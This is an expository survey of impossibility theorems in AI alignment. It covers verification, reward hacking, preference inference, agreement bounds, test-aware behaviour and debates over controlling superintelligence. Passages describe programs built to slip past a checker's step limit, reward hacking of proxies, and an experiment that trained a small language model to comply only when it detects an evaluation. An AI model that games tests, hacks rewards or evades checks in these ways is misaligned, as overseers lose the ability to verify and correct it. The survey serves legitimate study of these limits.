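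One can certify that a program breaks the "never" rule by giving the number of steps after which it performs the forbidden operation, and anyone can check this by running the program for that long. But no system of certificates covers every program that follows the rule. For any computation M, one can write a program that simulates M and then performs the forbidden operation. This program follows the rule exactly when M never stops, so a certificate for it would prove that M never stops. If such certificates existed for every M that never stops, one could solve the halting problem by running M while searching for a certificate, which is impossible.

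For the other two rules, the same trick works in both directions.

| Rule | Program that follows the rule exactly when M never stops | Program that breaks the rule exactly when M never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Runs M, then performs the forbidden operation | None, because every breach can be certified |
| Confidential | Runs M, then publishes the secret bit | Publishes 0 at once if the bit is 0, but runs M first if it is 1 |
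| Eventually | On input n, runs M for n steps, then answers unless M has stopped | Runs M, then answers |

Leaks are hard to confirm because the model doesn't include timing. If one run has published something and the other hasn't, the second may just be slower. The result might be different if the observer could see the timing.

M can be an ordinary-looking calculation. One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture.

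Pérez-Acle also proved which rules about visible behaviour allow certificates for every program that follows them. They are the rules for which a finite record can show that a program complies, whatever it does later, and for which all such records can be listed mechanically. "Publishes a signed statement on input 0" is such a rule, but rules of the form "never" or "for every input, eventually" are not. Pérez-Acle advises people who write requirements to use the certifiable form where they can. But these rules are easier to certify partly because they require less, since a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

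Any sound set of certificates also misses a safe program that is not much longer than the code that checks the certificates. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker cannot certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, whose code ranged from 64 to 409 characters, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

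### What a time limit costs, and what a checker can guarantee

If a rule covers only the first T steps, whether a program obeys it is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see. A checker that is always right can't do much better than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code, then perform the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing otherwise. Any verdict that arrives well before step T is then wrong. The length of such a program grows only with the logarithm of T, so a short program can require a very long check.

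In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, at eight step limits from 8 to 1,024. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that stopped at half the limit, were always wrong.

For a "never" rule, this drawback need not prevent safe use. The gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. The sandbox must be able to recognise the operation, which is easy when the operation is deleting a file but much harder when it is manipulating a person.

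The positive result uses the fact that a gatekeeper rarely has to classify every program. Let O be the programs it must admit and P the programs that follow the rule. The gatekeeper must admit everything in O and nothing outside P, but it may admit or reject the rest of P. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set A contains all of O and nothing outside P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, A need not be decidable, and it is enough that each member of A has a certificate.

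The Linux checker for eBPF programs works this way, admitting programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. How many safe programs a list leaves out depends on how crude it is. Among small programs modelled as finite-state machines, a list of only those that contain no forbidden operation covers 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states, but 47.3 per cent of those with five. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, O equals P and no such list exists.

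### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

To see how often the difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent ever performed the forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. For the longest programs, the share missed fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and 0.2 per cent with 32. With 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and with 128 or more it missed none.

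However long the test for confidentiality ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. Nearly all of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The error rates leave out programs whose true behaviour the study couldn't establish, and those are probably the hardest to check. Random strings of instructions are also unlike the code an AI writes. But the conclusion fits the proofs, which all rely on programs built to defeat a checker.

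Defeating a particular test can be much easier than those proofs suggest. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 63, that is step 129, one step after the end of the 128-step test that caught every unsafe random program. The error rates on random programs therefore provide little assurance if an AI has learned to produce whatever the gate accepts. Moser and colleagues add that hiding the gate's code makes such programs harder to find but does not eliminate them.

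### Checking neural networks

These theorems concern programs in general, but most current AI systems are neural networks of fixed size. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem does not cover language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. The relevant result for these models is that checking a network is NP-hard, which Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 for networks built from ReLU units.

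A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But k units have up to 2^k on/off patterns, and in the worst case every known method has to go through an enormous number of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists similar results, including one for a simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind language models. It adds that these results do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

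Agarwal combines the hardness result with a second theorem, about testing, into a trilemma. No checker can certify every aligned system, reject every misaligned one, and run in polynomial time, though any two of these are possible. To illustrate the testing theorem, suppose a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between the two, so a finite set of tests that misses this gap cannot tell them apart.

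That is true of a checker that has access only to outputs. A checker that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, so the proof applies to testing but not to inspection. Gumbau Mezquita's further claim, that a changing system can evade any practical check, has the same limitation, because it assumes that the checker observes the system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. Nobody yet knows how to read alignment from the billions of weights in a large model, but neither theorem shows that it is impossible.

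Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to keep its output at or above 0.5 on a square region, and checked it with a fast method that never certifies wrongly. The method certified up to 49 per cent of the region but gave no answer for 64 per cent or more. This is little evidence of impossibility, because an exact check would be quick: each unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, each of which could be checked. The network also classified only 95 per cent of test points correctly, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in part of the region.

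The table sets out what each theorem covers and what remains possible.

| Theorem | Systems covered | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues on harm | All programs, or a system that may run any of them with unlimited effects | Proofs about particular systems, and limits on what they run or affect |
| Gumbau Mezquita on finite systems | All finite systems at once | Exhaustive checks of one fixed system, if it is small enough |
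| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | All programs, under certain rules of change | Systems that allow only modifications proved to preserve safety |
| Moser and colleagues on gates | All proposed updates | Gates that demand proofs and miss some improvements, or exact checks of a time-limited score |
| Löb's theorem | Agents that must prove their own formal system sound | Weaker successors, reasoning with probabilities, or checks on outputs |
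| Pérez-Acle on certificates | All programs, with no time limit | Certifying breaches of "never" rules, and admitting a checkable set of safe programs |
| Pérez-Acle on time limits | All programs, judged on their first T steps | Running each program in a sandbox, or faster checks that sometimes give no answer |
| Agarwal on exact checks | Feedforward networks, in the worst case | Exact checks of small networks, and fast checks over part of the input range |
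| Agarwal on testing | Any system, if the checker sees only finitely many outputs | Inspecting the system's internals, and statistical estimates of its error rate |

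## What do the theorems say about human values, learned goals and agreement?

The theorems about verification assume that somebody has already specified what a safe system does. People must first settle what they want, turn it into a goal that a machine can pursue, and find out whether the machine has adopted it. Researchers have published impossibility results about all three steps. Some restate limits that philosophers, economists or software testers already knew, and a few depend on how AI systems learn.

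### Ranking populations

A computer system that allocates doctors' time and hospital money affects how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have. Its designers therefore face a question from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Gustaf Arrhenius and other philosophers have proved that no ranking of such outcomes can meet certain requirements that each look reasonable. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied their theorems to AI. One of them has four conditions:

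1. Dominance addition: it does not make things worse to raise everyone's welfare and also add people whose lives are worth living.
2. Inequality aversion: if enough badly-off people join a well-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
3. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
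4. Quality: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose a thousand people with a welfare of 100 satisfy the quality condition, and a welfare of 3 or less counts as barely worth living. Raising the thousand to 101 and adding a million people at 1 does not make things worse. Giving everyone a welfare of 2 instead is at least as good, if a million newcomers are enough. Raising everyone to 3 is better still. So about a million people at 3 are better than the original thousand at 100, which the quality condition forbids. This is a cycle like Condorcet's, except that each step is an ethical judgement instead of a majority vote.

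The theorem assumes a complete ranking, in which any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better than the other. Any system that maximises a single number has such a ranking. Learning the number from human feedback doesn't change this, as Eckersley points out, because the learned number still ranks every outcome.

Eckersley avoids the theorem by letting the system treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two of the four conditions must stay undecided, because any three together imply the opposite of the fourth. A system could instead spread its confidence over many complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one condition, so the four conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

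Eckersley recommends that AI systems in high-stakes settings always have some uncertainty of this kind. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain ones mostly won't. The hospital system still has to decide what to do with its money. It could ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Some philosophers would instead give up the quality condition, but he thinks it's irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree about it.

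As Eckersley says, the cycle does not depend on AI, and a health ministry with fixed rules faces the same problem. The limit was already known, and he added a calculation of how uncertain any decision-maker must be to respect all the conditions.

### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to teach a language model what people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, an algorithm fits a reward function to their comparisons, and training then pushes the model towards answers with a high reward. Since people disagree, fitting the reward function is a kind of vote. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests this step against two standards from social choice. Pareto optimality, one of Arrow's conditions, requires the reward function to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency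 requires that if some possible reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted one ranks the answers the same way.

The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)), where r is the reward. It finds the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely. Ge and colleagues proved that when r is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features, this method and a broad family of similar ones fail both standards.

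The problem can arise with only four answers. In the example below, 60 per cent of people give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and 40 per cent give them weights of −1 and 0. Everyone compares every pair of answers, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gives the features weights of about 0.19 and 0.13.

| Answer | Features | Reward for the 60 per cent | Reward for the 40 per cent | Fitted reward |
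|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 and 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted reward is higher for C. To rank D above C, the second weight must be more than twice the first, and such weights fit the other comparisons badly. C and D are nearly identical, so ranking them in the wrong order worsens the fit very little. The fitted ranking also fails the majority standard, because the majority's weights of 1 and 3 would produce the majority's ranking.

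This limit does come from machine learning, because a linear reward function can produce only some rankings. Every standard voting method can output any ranking, so it respects unanimous preferences. If the reward could take any value for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model would give the same ranking as the Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences but can go against the majority.

Ge and colleagues also found a rule that meets both standards for linear rewards. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest count. In the example, it ranks the answers A, B, D, C. The rule runs in polynomial time, but it requires the majority preference for every pair, and real participants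 compare only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the rest. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

Later work is closer to practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that handles partial preferences and majority cycles, and breaks the two standards less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result on clones, which are near-copies of an answer that can distort a fitted reward. Reweighting the comparisons is enough to prevent this distortion.

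### What a choice reveals

Learning from comparisons assumes that people choose, at least roughly, what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what one can infer without that assumption.

Suppose Ana can choose tea or coffee and always chooses tea. Different explanations predict this same behavior. One is that she wants tea and reasons well. Tea is worth 1 to her and coffee is worth 0, and she picks the drink with the higher value. Another is that she wants coffee and reasons backwards. Tea is worth −1 to her and coffee is worth 0, and she picks the drink with the lower value. A third is that she has no preference and drinks tea regardless.

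Observing more of a person's behaviour doesn't help determine what they want. A planner is the procedure that turns a person's wants into actions, and reversing both the wants and the planner leaves every action the same in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into exactly that behaviour. Asking the person what they want doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is more behaviour, and someone whose planner is reversed might give the wrong answer.

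If a helper doesn't know whether Ana wants tea or coffee and always serves tea, it does as badly as possible when she wants coffee. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to half of that maximum, and no other policy guarantees a lower one.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The backwards version of Ana needs only two extra minus signs. The version in which she wants nothing is about as short as any explanation can be, since it just lists what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved both points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argued, without proof, that the explanation people would accept is longer because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance,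 people pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The way around this is to build in what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann point to one promising attempt, which starts by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors and then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic mistakes.

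The first part of the argument is old. Armstrong and Mindermann describe it as an instance of David Hume's point that facts alone don't imply what ought to be. Economists who infer preferences from purchases have likewise had to assume that buyers are rational. The new part is that favoring simpler hypotheses doesn't solve the problem here, although it does in many other settings where the data fit too many hypotheses. Preferences can still be learned if designers supply an assumption, and "people usually try to get what they want" is not a controversial one. The hard cases are those in which people make systematic mistakes, such as addiction or poor planning, because the choice of assumption then changes the answer.

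### Rewards that stand in for other rewards

Even designers who know what they want usually give a system something simpler to maximise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call this simpler target a proxy, and call it unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true reward of 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more of the two rewarded rooms adds at least 1 to the true reward and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together,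 though the true reward is lower.

The first proxy, which looked safe, is hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms nine times in ten earns a proxy reward of 1.8 and a true reward of 2.8. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 2 while the true reward falls to 2.

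Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the system takes each action in each state. If the two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and a system that can vary its frequencies freely can make that change. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, since both leave room for small changes.

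If the system must instead choose from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Along the way, some policies tie for the first time, and the reward at that point is such a proxy because it never reverses the true reward's order of any two policies.

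Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized." The claim about safety goes beyond the theorem, which only shows that the learned reward and the true reward rank some pair of policies differently. Training may never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, partly because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change instead. Besides restricting policies, they suggest limiting how hard a system optimises, or using methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitating people.

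Later researchers replaced the definition. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. If the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, its true reward is 1.5, and optimising the proxy raises it to at least 2. If it starts by cleaning each room nine times in ten, its true reward is 2.7, and optimising the proxy may lower it to 2, which would count as hacking. Unhackable proxies are possible under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a proxy with human feedback and proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable in this sense.

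The theorem makes part of Goodhart's law precise. Its mathematics is close to a fact economists have known since the 1940s, that a person's ranking of all possible gambles determines their utility function except for its scale and zero point. But the theorem also shows how the answer depends on the available policies, which is useful to people who train AI systems because they have some control over which policies a system can learn.

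### How much communication agreement takes

The cleaning robot had one true reward, but when many people and systems have many objectives, they may first have to agree on them. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how much communication that takes. The setup has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages. They count as agreeing when, with high probability, their expected values for each objective are within ε of each other.

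Suppose two agents each know one secret number and must agree on the sum. Each agent's estimate has to follow from what it knows, so they can't settle on an arbitrary figure. If their estimates must match to within a thousandth, one agent has to send about ten bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. For M unrelated sums, they need M times as many bits. With N agents, every pair has to agree, and the number of pairs grows with the square of N. The current version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives a worst-case minimum of a constant times MN² log(1/ε) bits, however clever the agents are, where ε is the largest allowed difference between estimates.

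Nayebi infers that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but that depends heavily on M, the number of objectives. With five objectives, ten agents, a tolerance of 0.01 and the constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound is about 3,300 bits, or some 400 characters of text. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if each state of the world needs its own objective. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. But a few principles may account for most of people's judgements, in which case agreeing on the principles would take far fewer bits. The theorem doesn't show which is the case.

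A stronger bound applies if each bit of a message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first work out a shared starting belief in a particular way. The minimum then also grows in proportion to the number of states, D, multiplied by the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. Nayebi also shows that agreement is always possible with at most a constant times MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the five objectives and ten agents above, with δ also at 0.01, the second term alone is about 10¹⁷, so the guarantee is far from practical.

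Agents with limited time also have to learn about the world from samples, which can miss rare events. If a disaster occurs in one state in a million, 10,000 random samples will miss it 99 per cent of the time. Nayebi concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in large environments, and recommends that designers seek agreement on a short list of values instead of all of them and concentrate oversight where mistakes are most dangerous.

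Both lessons are sensible, but neither is specific to AI, since the result would apply equally to a committee of people. Nayebi's analysis extends work by Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, and by Scott Aaronson, who calculated in 2005 how many messages they need to reach agreement. Nayebi added multiple objectives and different starting beliefs. Agreement is also not the same as alignment, since a persuasive system could lead everyone to agree on something they would later regret.

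### Systems that recognise a test

Tests are the most common way to find out what goals a system has acquired. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved that tests cannot always identify these goals. The proof assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions, that the system can use clues about whether it is being tested, and that two possible sets of goals lead to the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test result can reveal which of the two sets the system has.

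The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the impossibility is universal. One of his examples is a robot that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time when the robot is in use. A robot that always avoids lava passes every test, and so does one that takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails.

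Software testers have long known that a finite set of tests leaves the untested cases open, which is also the point of Agarwal's theorem about thresholds. Santos-Grueiro adds that the test itself can influence the behaviour, so more tests of the same kind provide no new information about what happens elsewhere. This also happens outside AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only then, which came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a neural network can learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. The network doesn't need any concept of a test, because it can simply respond to some feature that tests happen to share.

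Santos-Grueiro also derived a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use, which suggests a way around the theorem. If I is the information that the system's inputs carry about which of the two situations it is in, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). Suppose the inputs contain only one clue, which points to the right situation 60 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.02 (in natural units), so a behaviour that never occurs in testing can occur at most about 20 per cent of the time in use. If tests were indistinguishable from use, the difference would be zero. Evaluators can therefore make progress with more realistic tests, although a harmful act that is rare in use may still not occur in a realistic test of limited length.

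To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when the signal was explicit, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied the same intent. Because he trained the model to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises on its own. He suggests supplementing tests with evidence from inside the model, but notes that researchers cannot yet tell whether an internal feature reflects lasting alignment or a habit that depends on the situation.

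## How much weight should an impossibility claim about alignment carry?

Theorems about verification, human values and testing all leave ways to proceed. Some researchers still conclude from such results that people can never control advanced AI, while others accept the theorems but think they hardly matter.

### The case against control, and the replies

The broadest claim is that humanity cannot safely stay in control of a superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, supports it with impossibility results from control theory, logic, economics and other fields. The argument is valid, but it assumes that controlling AI requires fully solving a problem that these results show to be unsolvable. No algorithm can find the faults in every program, but engineers could check the Airbus A340's flight software because they had to check only one program.

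Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He points out that cryptographers also study the worst case, and that a solution to the hardest case would handle the easier ones too. That is a good reason to look for a solution to the hardest case, but a proof that none exists would leave the easier cases open. Yampolskiy grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He expects that people will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances, but this is a forecast about what people will build.

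He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls the problem solvable. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem can be solved before they invest in it. Distributed computing often worked differently. Lamport, for example, found Paxos while trying to prove that no such algorithm could exist. Where the burden should fall depends on the goal. A company that wants to release a powerful system should have to show that it is safe enough, whether or not anyone has settled the general question. A researcher who wants to spend a year on a new method needs only a reasonable chance of success.

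Other researchers want to make the study of such limits a field. Remmelt, in *Limits to Control*, gives it three aims: to find fundamental limits on controlling fully autonomous AI, to identify how such AI could change its surroundings beyond those limits, and to derive a contradiction with long-term safety. Safety here means only that AI keeps the environment within the range humans need to survive, which is a lower standard than perfection. The time span is more demanding. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. A system with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year has a 26 per cent chance of one within 300 years, but over unlimited time disaster is certain. A proof that covers unlimited time could therefore rule out systems that would probably be safe for centuries.

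Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field, but his pessimism isn't based on impossibility theorems. Yudkowsky (2008) warned against declaring "friendly" AI impossible before studying the problem in detail. Such a claim covers every design that anyone will ever think of, and a single working design would refute it. In 2022 he added that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he doesn't mean provable or perfect alignment. He would accept a system that performs some enormous engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He worries that people will have to succeed on their first try with a dangerous system, using the techniques they have, and he doesn't claim that the problem would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. A theorem that rules out perfect guarantees therefore neither supports nor weakens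 his argument.

Gerrit Großmann takes a position between these in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He thinks people can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and worst-case results don't rule this out. But he considers worst-case analysis appropriate for judging a general guarantee, because such a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. He responds similarly to *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantees would depend on the model being accurate, which is a strong assumption in a changing world.

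Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfection, but warns that rare failures accumulate. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. This may be tolerable if a failure means a wrong answer, but not if a single failure could kill many people. A 90 per cent chance of a day without failures would require a failure rate of about one in a billion.

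### What kind of guarantee the theorems deny

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy sorts impossibility results into five categories according to what causes the difficulty.

| Category | Source of the difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proof cannot settle every question | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Inferring what people want from what they do |
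| Induction | Limited experience fits many explanations | "No free lunch" theorems, by which all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems |
| Trade-offs | Several demands conflict | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | A solution takes too much time or memory | Imitating some deep neural networks with shallow ones |

Brcic and Yampolskiy call the deductive results the most damning for AI safety, but find that these results rule out only a 100 per cent guarantee. Probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, and the survey leaves open how high a probability is enough.

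The survey also reads some of the other theorems narrowly. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy cites this as evidence, and it might suggest that only another superintelligence could control a superintelligence. The survey notes that the theorem covers optimal regulators, and that a good enough one need not be optimal. For example, a thermostat can keep a room comfortable without modelling the air currents in it.

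### Six questions

A reader can test any impossibility claim about alignment by asking the following questions in order.

1. Is the proof valid, and does the conclusion follow from it? *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) uses one theorem to dismiss several research programmes, including Constitutional AI, which trains models with written principles, and debate between AI systems. It relies on the further premise that these methods need a universal approximator, a class of networks that can come close to any continuous function. Such a class does contain harmful functions, but a trained network computes only one function.

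2. Is the formal goal the one people need? *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an accurate, trusted AI system must fail to solve some problems that humans can provably solve. The result depends on formal definitions under which the system must sometimes abstain to avoid error. The paper acknowledges that safety and trust have many aspects that its definitions leave out. People may be content with a system that is occasionally wrong.

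3. Which systems does "all" cover? Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents made of a language model connected to a general computing device. No algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on context, values and running time, the question becomes decidable. It is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for every case of such a problem, so the difficulty remains, but it is no longer impossible to overcome in principle.

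4. Does the result hold for typical cases, or only against an adversary? Many proofs about verification use a program built to defeat its checker. Such programs matter less if nobody is trying to produce them.

5. What is the cheapest way around? *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) analyses a loop in which one program proposes attacks on another and a checker tests each proposal. Finding no attack within a fixed number of attempts usually doesn't prove that the target is safe. It does if one can calculate in advance how far the search has to go, as for the systems with a step limit that Melo and colleagues proposed. The undecidability result then no longer applies.

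6. Does the argument prove too much? CSER suggested that an argument like the one about containing superintelligence would apply to all programs. If an argument implies that nobody should trust a pocket calculator, it sets the wrong standard of trust. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) concedes that its limit on language models applies equally to human reasoners, and regards this as evidence of how fundamental the limit is. But people already rely on one another despite that limit, so it can't by itself be a reason to reject AI.

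### Testing one proof

Yampolskiy's shortest proof is simple enough to test with all six questions. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or disobeys. No AI can therefore follow every order, and Yampolskiy concludes that safe explicit control, in which the AI takes orders literally, is impossible.

The proof is valid if the order refers to itself. If it meant "disobey my next order", the AI could comply without contradiction.

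The formal goal is literal obedience to every order, which Yampolskiy doesn't consider desirable. An earlier version of the paper, *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control it uses common sense and stops on the shoulder. Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control it stops at the gym without being told to, because the passenger could use a workout. Most passengers would probably prefer the shoulder or the rest stop. The paradox doesn't arise for a car that may treat a senseless order as a mistake.

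"All" covers every system that can receive the order, which excludes a tic-tac-toe program that accepts only the numbers of squares. Typical orders aren't paradoxical, and an adversary who gave this one would gain nothing if the AI replied that it couldn't comply. The easiest way around the problem is to let the system reject contradictory orders, and users lose almost nothing if it does.

The argument also proves too much. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that it applies to explicit control over humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. Yet armies, which rely on explicit orders, still function. The survey lists the theorem as proved "under degenerate conditions".

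So the proof is correct but should carry almost no weight in a decision about AI. Yampolskiy also makes a more serious argument, that people cannot indefinitely control something more intelligent than they are. He reasons that the controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system, so people would need one controlled superintelligence before they could build another. But a simple mechanism can restrict a complicated one, as the seL4 kernel restricts the programs it runs. It is much less clear that simple restrictions would hold against a system that can persuade its operators to remove them, and the "Disobey!" proof doesn't address that.

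### How far a theorem should move an estimate

Suppose someone thinks a goal has a 60 per cent chance of being achievable if a theorem doesn't apply to it, and no chance if the theorem does. If the theorem has a 10 per cent chance of applying, the goal's overall chance is 0.9 × 60, or 54 per cent. If the theorem has a 70 per cent chance of applying, the overall chance is 0.3 × 60, or 18 per cent.

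These figures assume the proof is valid. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains an error, the theorem's chance of applying in the first case falls from 10 to 9 per cent, and the goal's overall chance rises from 54 to 54.6 per cent. In the second case, the goal's overall chance rises from 18 to 22.2 per cent. Both changes are small compared with the 36-point difference between the two cases. Checking a proof by computer is worthwhile, but it rarely changes the estimate much unless the proof was seriously in doubt.

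An impossibility theorem applies to a real project only if people need the goal as the theorem defines it, the theorem covers the project's systems, and there is no practical way around it. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, the theorem has a 10 per cent chance of applying. Raising them to 90, 90 and 86 per cent gives about 70 per cent. Two people who accept the same proof can therefore reach very different estimates of whether it applies.

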